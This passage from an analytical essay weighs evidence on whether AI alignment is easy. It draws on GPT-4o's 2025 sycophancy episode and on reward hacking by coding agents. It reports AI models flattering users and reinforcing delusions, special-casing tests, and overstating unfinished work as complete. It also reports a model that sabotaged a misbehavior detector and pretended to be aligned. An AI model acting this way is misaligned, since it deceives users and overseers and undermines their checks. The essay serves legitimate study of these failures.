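The odds fall to 4 to 3, which lowers the optimist's credence to about 57 percent. The optimist still thinks alignment is more likely to be easy than hard, but is much less sure.

Now suppose the optimist looks back and says that failures like this were always to be expected, even if alignment is easy. That raises the 0.3 to 0.9:

4/1 × 0.9/0.9 = 4/1

The credence returns to 80 percent, as if nothing had happened. The accusation is that the optimist changed the probability after seeing the result, and had no reason to change it except the result.

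An optimist can have a good reason to say that a failure is equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard. If Shlegeris's guess about the Hugging Face break-in were confirmed, and some of the models had received no alignment training, an optimist could honestly give the break-in a probability of 0.9 in both cases. Other people could check that reason, because it would be a fact about the incident.

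One test is what the optimist would have concluded if the failure had not happened. On the original numbers, good behavior has a probability of 0.7 if alignment is easy and 0.1 if it is hard, so seeing it would have raised the odds that alignment is easy to 28 to 1, or about 97 percent. On the revised numbers, good behavior has a probability of 0.1 either way, so seeing it would have left the odds unchanged. Anyone who says that a failure is not evidence should therefore accept that its absence would not have been evidence either. An optimist who counts polite chatbots as evidence but dismisses manipulative ones as bugs is using one set of numbers for good news and another for bad, much like Boudry's astrologer.

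Not everyone started from 0.3. Someone who already expected some sycophancy, as Simplicia did, would have given it a high probability in either case, so seeing it should have changed their view very little.

| What happens | Probability if alignment is easy | Probability if alignment is hard | Credence that it is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 80% |
| One failure | 0.3 | 0.9 | 57% |
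| One failure, with the first number revised afterwards | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% |
| No failure | 0.7 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Three independent failures | 0.3 each | 0.9 each | 13% |
| Three failures, mostly from one cause | 0.3, then 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.9, then 0.95 and 0.95 | 49% |

Several failures together can lower the credence far more than one. If three of them are independent, each divides the odds by three, so 4 to 1 becomes 4 to 27 and the credence drops to about 13 percent. A person who dismisses each failure separately because no single one is decisive can miss their combined effect.

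But failures with a shared cause are weaker evidence. Suppose three products misbehave because their developers all used the same faulty way of scoring answers. After the first failure, the other two are hardly surprising, whether alignment is easy or hard, so they lower the credence only from 57 to 49 percent in the last row of the table.

The failures of spring 2025 were probably somewhere between these extremes. If o3 invented its sources and Claude 3.7 rigged its tests because training had rewarded the appearance of success, a critic who treats them as two separate pieces of evidence is counting roughly the same evidence twice. GPT-4o's flattery may have been more of a separate problem. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter guessed that o3 was "undercooked", with too little of the usual training in helpfulness and honesty, and called the new GPT-4o almost its polar opposite, if anything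 a little too socially competent. But the commenter was guessing from outside OpenAI, and someone who thinks both companies rewarded whatever pleased people would be more inclined to see a common cause.

### Todd, Patel and the meanings of "alignment by default"

An exchange in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* looks at first like moving the goalposts. In April 2025, after o3's release, the writer Benjamin Todd said that language models "were aligned by default" and that agents trained with reinforcement learning reward hack by default. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought this seemed right. Caleb Parikh replied that it was right only if RLHF isn't reinforcement learning and Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot that had threatened users in early 2023, wasn't misaligned. Wildeford called this a really good point.

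Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of Todd's claim but not its wording. In his view, the usual training aligns chatbots "to the vibes", which is good enough for many purposes. These models weren't capable enough to work as agents, but they also couldn't find most of the ways to cheat. Once developers train reasoning agents with much more RL, the agents can cheat and have a reason to.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the contrast was so sharp. He said that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, isn't aligned by default either, and that people had to work out the further training that makes it behave. He also asked whether training agents in many different environments could solve reward hacking, since an agent would then have to learn general skills instead of one environment's loopholes. Mowshowitz thought it wouldn't, because finding and using loopholes is itself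 a general skill.

Patel's last question, the most important for this dispute, was whether we might be living in the alignment-by-default world after all if companies have to solve reward hacking to make their models useful. He thought it would be weird if companies made agents reliable in every situation except those that involve taking over the world.

Mowshowitz answered that most people use "alignment by default" to mean that models don't reward hack to begin with. Patel had instead said that companies will, by default, work hard to fix reward hacking, at least where it does visible harm. Mowshowitz agreed that alignment is commercially valuable, and thought companies were investing far too little in it even on commercial grounds. But he argued that the known fixes mostly hide the problem, because developers can penalize only the cheating they detect, and so may teach a model to cheat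 where they won't detect it.

Garriga-Alonso later used the phrase in another way. He stressed that nobody had observed models scheming to take over the world, and asked why they would suddenly start. Reward hacking doesn't contradict that claim, but it contradicts what Mowshowitz took to be the usual claim.

| Meaning of "alignment by default" | Who holds it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
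| Learning to predict text is enough | Nobody in the exchange; Patel and Mowshowitz both reject it | Base models that need more training before they behave well, as they do |
| The usual chatbot training makes models roughly aligned | Todd, about language models before RL agents; Mowshowitz in part | Chatbots that turn on their users, as Sydney did |
| Models don't reward hack to begin with | Most people who use the phrase, according to Mowshowitz | Models that cheat after ordinary training, as Claude 3.7 did |
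| Companies will fix misbehavior because it makes their products less useful | Patel, as a question | Serious misbehavior that continues, or becomes hidden, despite that pressure |
| Models trained as they are now won't start plotting to take over | Garriga-Alonso | A model that plots a takeover without anyone prompting it to |

Someone could move the goalposts by going down this table, first claiming that models don't cheat and then, once they do, that companies will fix it. Neither Todd nor Patel does that in this exchange.

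Nobody in the exchange cites an earlier statement by Todd that RL agents would be well behaved, so the accusation fails at the first question. Todd wasn't making an excuse either, since half of his statement was the bad news that the newer kind of training routinely produces cheating. Parikh was objecting to the statement's accuracy, and Sydney is a good reason to think that Todd had described the earlier chatbots too kindly.

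Todd's statement also implies that later RL agents will reward hack unless developers do something about it. Claude Opus 4.5's cheating on impossible tasks, seven months later, fits that prediction. But Todd deserves only modest credit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos gave a programme no credit for predicting what its rivals or conventional wisdom already predicted. By late April 2025 anyone could see that o3 and Claude 3.7 cheated, and pessimists had long expected models to cheat.

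Patel's question comes closer to a redefinition, because it offers a sense in which alignment could still be the default even though models had started to cheat. But Mowshowitz doesn't quote Patel making a stronger claim earlier, and a commenter had already made a version of the commercial argument under Byrnes's post in December 2023.

Patel's suggestion could also be proved wrong. If it is right, cheating should become rarer everywhere as companies sell more reliable agents, including in high-stakes situations where nobody is watching. On Mowshowitz's account, visible cheating will become rarer while hidden cheating continues. Both accounts predict a fall in visible cheating, so neither man could fairly cite one as evidence against the other. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to look for cheating in situations where the information given to the model suggests that nobody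 would find it.

### Setting the goalposts in advance

A few people have followed Popper's advice and set out their criteria before the evidence came in, or have asked others to, as Byrnes did with Belrose and Pope. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that he would be more relaxed about AI once models stopped strategizing about how to deceive their users "millions of times a day". His second condition was research on models' inner workings showing that the fix had not just hidden the deception. That condition is directly relevant to the disagreement between Patel and Mowshowitz.

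Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale for the difficulty of alignment, which Hubinger also uses in his 2025 essay. It runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" (a famously hard problem in computer science) to "impossible". People can use it to compare their general outlooks quickly. But the marks describe how much work alignment will take and what kind, and it is hard to say which single incident would move someone from one mark to the next.

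Another published scale is more useful for settling accusations because it gives examples of what to expect at different levels of difficulty. Simple reward hacking is near the easy end, and models that deceive their developers or manipulate their own training are much higher. Optimists who accept this scale can treat an ordinary case of a model rigging a test as consistent with their view, and pessimists can't present it as proof that alignment is very hard. But the optimists would have to concede a lot if models began to deceive their developers systematically without anyone setting them up to do it.

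Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post *How will we update about scheming?* discusses one such danger, that a model will hide its real aims and behave well until it has a chance to act on them. Greenblatt put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for the first AIs that could replace top human experts, and discussed what he might learn before then that would change his estimate. For example, he thought scheming more likely in models that can do a lot of complex reasoning without writing it down. He has since lowered his estimate for the period before AI fully automates AI research, mostly because he now expects less of this hidden reasoning by then. He had named that factor in the original post, so he did not invent it afterwards to justify the change.

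*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a similar change of mind. Its estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold fell from about 25 percent to about 15 percent. The new evidence therefore roughly halved the odds, from 1 to 3 to about 1 to 6. The essay argues that reward hacking hadn't raised the estimate because current reward hacks mostly don't encourage the particular kinds of unintended behavior that favor schemers. Critics can check whether hacks in later models do. The starting figure is less useful to them, because it is only what the writer "might have guessed" in 2022.

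## Was chatbot sycophancy a product bug or an alignment failure?

OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The model did something its developer had said it shouldn't do, so the update was an alignment failure by definition. It was also a release mistake that OpenAI reversed within days. The dispute is over whether the episode is evidence that alignment is hard.

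### The update of 25 April

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison found it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and gave much more detail.

By then OpenAI had updated GPT-4o five times since launching it in May 2024. For each update, the company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together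 they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The results of the tests it ran were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and user trials and launched the new version, which it later described as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the expert testers.

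The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. The old prompt, which the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces, included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI started restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

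### How training on approval produces flattery

When reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, their relative weights matter. Suppose there are only two, with a weight of w on the thumbs:

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

Suppose a user shares a bad business plan and the model can give a frank or a flattering answer. In this invented example, the frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from the thumbs ratings, while the flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings have a weight w of 0.2 and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, and training makes frankness more common. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Flattery scores higher whenever w is above one third. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding flattery, even if the main signal always scores frank answers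 higher. Over many thousands of prompts, the model learns whatever the higher-scoring answers have in common.

OpenAI's user trial was a poor safeguard for the same reason. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in the trial.

But people don't prefer flattery as strongly as this story suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, examined three collections of human judgments about pairs of AI answers. In an Anthropic collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in a collection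 that sampled people in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. However, when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap rose to 23.4 points. Chatbot Arena voters are more like people clicking a thumbs-up button than paid raters are, so OpenAI's new signal may have been unusually bad.

Companies can also produce flattery without user feedback, because training a model to be kind can make it slightly more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model against 20 such sets of instructions, and against 20 opposite sets. After 1,000 steps, the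 models trained on the original instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the average gap grew steadily during training. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. With randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways.

Training on human approval may not be the only source of sycophancy. In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported it even in an Anthropic model that had not been trained on human feedback. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* disputes that the finding extends to OpenAI's models.

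### The case for a product bug

On the product-bug reading, OpenAI made a specific mistake, found it and corrected it. The company identified the changes that had probably made the model more sycophantic and removed them by restoring the earlier version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch.

OpenAI went further than undoing the update. In training GPT-5, it used examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much and taught the model not to. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that sycophantic replies on targeted tests fell from 14.5 percent to 5.2 percent. In early trials with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. The targeted tests compared GPT-5 with the most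 recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so the improvement was more than a return to normal.

Outside researchers found an improvement too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had another AI play a user who was sliding into mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns and graded every reply. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5, counting flattery, harmful advice, and replies that reinforced a delusion or heightened emotions. The researchers concluded that company policy can influence these behaviors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, which drew on more than 170 mental health experts, further reduced poor responses to people in distress, by 65 to 80 percent.

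These results are good evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy a lot when they try, but they don't show that the problem went away. In a small study of 56 conversations, Kirgis and colleagues still counted nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn from GPT-5, which flattered the simulated user more often than it pushed back. They also compared their results with an earlier benchmark's test of GPT-5 through the API. In mid-August, days after OpenAI announced its better scores, the model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in conversations of this kind. By early October the ratio had reversed. A company can apparently fix a good deal in two months, but a low score on its own targeted test doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in a long conversation with a deluded user.

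*GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the worry that training against obvious flattery will teach models to flatter in ways users don't notice, though it grants that making flattery subtler is a large improvement in the short run.

### The argument that ChatGPT knew better

Yudkowsky and Soares make the opposing case in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, using an imaginary man called John. John agrees that calling a pre-psychotic person a genius will inflame a psychosis and that this is bad, but he still tells his pre-psychotic friends that they are geniuses. Yudkowsky and Soares would not want to give John a lot of power, however helpful he was to everyone else, and they think the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT.

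The supplement's best example is the case of Allan Brooks. One chatbot had drawn him into a delusion, and he escaped partly by asking a second chatbot, which quickly recognized the first one's claims as baseless. But New York Times journalists tested the second chatbot and found that it could slip into the same behavior. The supplement also stresses how long the problem lasted. Most of the cases it lists became public well after the April rollback, and it describes ChatGPT as still obsequious on 19 August.

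This is a problem for the optimists' premise that a model that learns human values will readily act on them, but the Brooks case allows another explanation. The second chatbot recognized the delusion when it saw the conversation for the first time, but failed when it had been part of the conversation from the start. It may have stopped recognizing the danger, rather than recognizing it and carrying on. Something similar may have happened to GPT-4o in the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues graded, where it suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and then less and less. GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on.

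Researchers could test this by pausing such a conversation and asking the model to assess the user. If it correctly described the delusion and then went back to encouraging it, the supplement's explanation would look much stronger. If it reported nothing wrong, the failure would look more like poor judgment, which optimists can more plausibly expect to improve as models become more capable.

OpenAI may also have been unwilling, rather than unable, to remove all the flattery. In its GPT-5 announcement, which the supplement quotes, the company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. According to the data company Surge AI, some users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic when it replaced GPT-4o. Unwillingness would be weaker evidence than inability that alignment is technically hard, but it would count just as much against the view that commercial pressure will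 produce alignment.

### What would count against the supplement's argument?

Yudkowsky and Soares said in August 2025 that companies would probably get this symptom under control, so they are not moving the goalposts if they repeat that prediction now that models have improved.

But they have made the argument hard to refute. They count months of failed fixes as evidence for their view, so they should count a quick and thorough fix as evidence against it. Instead, they argue in advance in the supplement that a successful patch would not address the cause. Their prediction that other weird behavior will turn up is also too easy to satisfy, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will always produce some.

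A sharper version would predict that fixes for sycophancy fail outside the situations that developers train and test on. Some evidence fits this prediction. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to elicit flattery, all 14 agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 7 percentage points and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The models also did worst with the users who most needed correcting, agreeing inappropriately with an average of 34.2 percent of messages that signaled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14 percent where the user seemed very open to it.

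Other results from the same study count against the sharper version. The profile raised the rate for Claude 4.6 Opus by only 0.3 points, and the Claude models' rates were close to zero on some kinds of question. A fix that generalizes should produce results like these, though the test used single, artificial messages. If models like these also stayed honest through weeks of conversation with real users who were losing touch with reality, the supplement's claim that training can only hide the problem would be less plausible.

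### Did chatbots cause the breakdowns?

Some of the people in the news stories that the supplement collects were already ill, such as a woman whose schizophrenia was under control until ChatGPT convinced her that she didn't have it and should stop her medication. Others had no history of mental illness. These people might have broken down anyway, since about 3 percent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, according to the supplement.

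The best estimate of scale comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company said that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the figure implies roughly 560,000 people a week.

That number can't show what caused their symptoms. If the 3 percent have one episode each, spread evenly over 60 years, then about 7,700 people in any group of 800 million would begin an episode in a given week even if chatbots had no effect. Many more would already be in the middle of one. OpenAI's count is far higher than 7,700, but it includes mania, long-standing illness and people who only sounded unwell, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT. Raicu also cites a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI,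 that AI companies tend to release information that makes them look in control of the problem.

The individual cases show that ChatGPT sometimes encouraged delusions and gave dangerous advice, but they don't show how many people would otherwise have stayed well. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots heavily.

The answer matters a great deal for public health and the courts. It matters less for the dispute about alignment because, as the John example shows, encouraging a delusion is bad conduct even if the person would have become ill anyway.

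Experiments on users give mixed evidence of harm. Cheng et al. (2026) reported in *Science* that when people ask for personal advice, AI models endorse their actions 49 percent more often than other people do. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions on topics such as investments, charity and public policy. Their chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average, apparently because the information it gave had more effect than the flattery. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to strengthen people's initial leanings.

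Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng's team compared a sycophantic AI with one designed not to be, while their own experiment compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering chatbot can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. Neither result provides much evidence about someone who spends weeks discussing a messianic mission with ChatGPT.

### Has sycophancy declined since 2025?

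Several groups have compared models over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with its predecessor. According to Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026), a Stanford team retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

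| Source | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5, targeted tests | Fell from 14.5% to 5.2% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5, long conversations in ChatGPT | Bad behavior, including flattery, fell by about two thirds |
| *The Granularity Gap* | Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 | Average score rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 54 models from eight companies | No clear rise over time |
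| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | "Markedly improved", with slightly more replies that were too discouraging |
| Gubailovsky, on the Stanford study | 20 models, mid-2024 to late 2026 | One of three quirks that grew stronger |

The tests define sycophancy differently, so their numbers aren't comparable, but together they suggest the extreme flattery of spring 2025 has receded and a milder kind has not. OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on mental health and emotional reliance, which shows that progress can reverse even within one company.

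The Stanford result is the hardest to reconcile with the product-bug reading. Nearly half of the 50 quirks had practically disappeared after an average of about 16 months, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Optimists can fairly cite invented references as a problem companies solved. But researchers had measured sycophancy by 2022, and it has outlasted many faults they described later. One likely reason is that a program can check whether a reference exists, while deciding whether a user deserves agreement takes judgment, and users often enjoy agreement they don't deserve.

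Companies also differ widely. Without any user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately between 0.18 and 47.88 percent of the time. Some of these models were old, but the results show that current methods can nearly eliminate sycophancy on a test of this kind and that not all companies have done so by default.

Market competition is also unlikely to eliminate sycophancy. Cheng et al. found that sycophantic AI made people more eager to keep using it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users in their experiment liked an extra-flattering chatbot less than an ordinary one, and suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users want. If so, competition would discourage another release like the one in April 2025 but leave everyday flattery at about its current level.

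### Which optimists had ruled it out?

The accusation of goalpost-moving holds only if some optimist had said chatbots wouldn't become sycophantic. Belrose and Pope had not said this, since their account of training implies that models will flatter users wherever raters reward it. Simplicia, the fictional optimist, expected some sycophancy. Garriga-Alonso's forecast came half a year after the rollback, too late to count as such a prediction.

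GPT-4o's flattery counts more against Todd's remark that language models had been aligned by default, because GPT-4o was just the kind of chatbot he meant. But a critic who accuses him of moving the goalposts would also have to show that he later dismissed the episode.

The April update challenges Pope's view the most, because in September 2023 he had seen no strong reason to expect OpenAI's assistants to suddenly become worse aligned, and the update was a sudden reversal. He could reasonably call it an exception, since it lasted only a few days and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. But he had used a run of well-behaved assistants as evidence for his view, so a badly behaved one also counts against it.

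The critics' record on this point is better. In December 2023, Marks warned about rewarding a model based on thumbs-up clicks. Sixteen months later, OpenAI added such clicks to its reward signal without testing for the result.

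## Does cheating by coding agents refute the claim that alignment is easy?

Cheating by coding agents refutes the optimistic claim that models with ordinary training don't reward hack. It also counts against the broader claim that AI is easy to steer, but how much depends on why agents cheat and whether developers can stop them.

In one way, the cheating is more surprising than the flattery. A flattering chatbot learns from people, who like compliments, while a coding agent usually learns from automated tests that either pass or fail. The agent can still learn to cheat because the tests check only what their author thought of checking.

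### How often agents cheat

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes "special-cased" tests. For example, if a test checks that a function returns 120 when the input is 5, the model might write a line that returns 120 for 5 instead of implementing the general rule. The code would then pass the test but fail on other inputs, such as 6.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found reward hacking by o3 in 8 of 1,087 runs on general software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model can see how its score is calculated on RE-Bench, which probably explains much of the difference.

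Anthropic also tests its models on tasks that no honest attempt can pass, so every pass is a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives reward hacking rates with and without an instruction not to cheat.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find hidden text in a simulated computer system. It counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. Some models searched the web for the answer, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and others attacked systems that weren't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results of the institute's 475 runs per model.

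| Test | Model | Runs with cheating | When told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, general software tasks | o3 | 0.7% | – |
| METR, RE-Bench | o3 | 30% | – |
| Anthropic, impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Anthropic, impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
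| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | – |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – |

None of these figures estimates how often a customer's agent cheats. METR's two rates for o3 alone differ by a factor of more than 40. Also, a model given an impossible task can't succeed honestly, though it can still report that it is stuck.

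*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that reward hacking has become much worse and more sophisticated as companies have scaled up RL. The table doesn't show it becoming more frequent. Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6, and the differences among OpenAI's three models are small enough to be due to chance. But the essay's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, is about severity, and a model that cheats less often than its predecessor can still do far more damage.

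### Overselling and unfinished work

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research describes a more mundane problem, drawn mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large tasks that are hard to check, the models skip the trickiest parts, stop early and report that they have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning it. In cases like this, if he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

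Greenblatt tried using another copy of the model as a reviewer. This helped, but some write-ups convinced the reviewer that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even after he had told it to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated also looked better despite accomplishing less, so the reviewer's assessment could be a poor guide to progress.

He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that RL caused it. If a grader can't check a task thoroughly, a model can get more reward by making its work look finished than by attempting a difficult part and visibly failing. Greenblatt doesn't think the models are plotting or deliberately sabotaging anything, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* likewise interprets his examples as trained reflexes rather than flexible pursuit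 of reward. Still, Greenblatt would call a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest".

His account is one experienced user's judgment and includes no counts. He says his use is unusual because he often leaves agents running alone for a long time on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see much less of this behavior.

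Garriga-Alonso's optimism a few months earlier may therefore have been justified for ordinary tasks. But if Greenblatt is right about the cause, more RL both makes models better at following developers' intent, as Garriga-Alonso thought, and teaches them to neglect that intent wherever nobody can easily check.

Greenblatt made testable forecasts. For tasks as close to the models' limits as the ones he was using, he gave about a 70 percent chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually gone. He thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer. Anthropic has since said that Claude Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned (The Next Web, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*).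 That fits his expectation of quick improvement, but code is fairly easy to check, so this improvement doesn't test his prediction about tasks where experts disagree.

### Does learning to cheat make a model worse in other ways?

If cheating stayed inside coding tasks, it would be mostly an expensive nuisance. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research published an experiment that suggested it might spread. They were studying emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. Their paper was called *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, and the experiment had three steps:

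1. They took a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it some ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described the cheats.
2. They used RL to train it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those cheats worked, and it learned to use them.
3. They tested how it behaved in other situations.

When the model learned to cheat during training, its behavior elsewhere got worse too. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehavior.

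Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. After RLHF on chat-style questions, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. This is some evidence against Pope's 2023 expectation that simple methods such as RLHF would keep working. According to Mowshowitz in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, removing examples of cheating from the training data didn't help.

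Three remedies did work:

- **Closing the loopholes**, so that the model couldn't cheat during training.
- **Broader safety training**, with RLHF on a wider variety of situations than chat.
- **Inoculation prompting**, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but it is no longer learning to do something it takes to be forbidden, and the other bad behavior mostly doesn't follow.

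Partial repairs also had some effect. When the cheats worked only half the time, the damage was roughly half as large.

Optimists and pessimists both said the result supported their view. Vie, who tests OpenAI's models for weaknesses as part of its red team, said it should move everyone "quite seriously in the direction of alignment being solvable", because developers could keep cheating from leading to malice. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied jokingly that developers could tell a model it is fine to disempower humanity, so that when it did, it wouldn't also become a psychopath.

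Habryka argued that inoculation prevents a side effect of cheating but not the cheating itself, and that nobody can give the model permission to cheat on a task that matters. Vie answered that people ought to be able to verify such tasks in some other way. Mowshowitz saw no reason to expect that, especially when the model is trying to get the best possible evaluation.

Habryka made the stronger argument in this exchange, but the result also partly supports Vie's position. Someone who had not expected cheating to make a model malicious should have become more pessimistic on learning that it can, then somewhat less so on learning that developers can prevent it. Someone who had already expected the link learned mainly that there are remedies. Habryka acknowledged that whether the evidence should make a person more or less optimistic depends on what they believed before.

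### Replications with different results

Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the result was specific to its models and training tasks, so researchers at UK AISI repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The models consistently cheated but did not consistently become misaligned.

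One of their most misaligned models misbehaved an average of 12.8 percent of the time across six tests. Most of that came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did 65 percent of the time. It averaged about 2 percent on the other five.

Golechha and colleagues also found that two of their four models became more misaligned after training on the invented documents, before any RL. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. The finding suggests that training a model on documents about cheating can cause some of the misalignment that Anthropic attributed to the cheating itself.

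In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with loopholes. They left out the documents and gave no hints, so the models had to discover the cheats themselves. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. But both scored about zero for misalignment on Anthropic's six tests, except on one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

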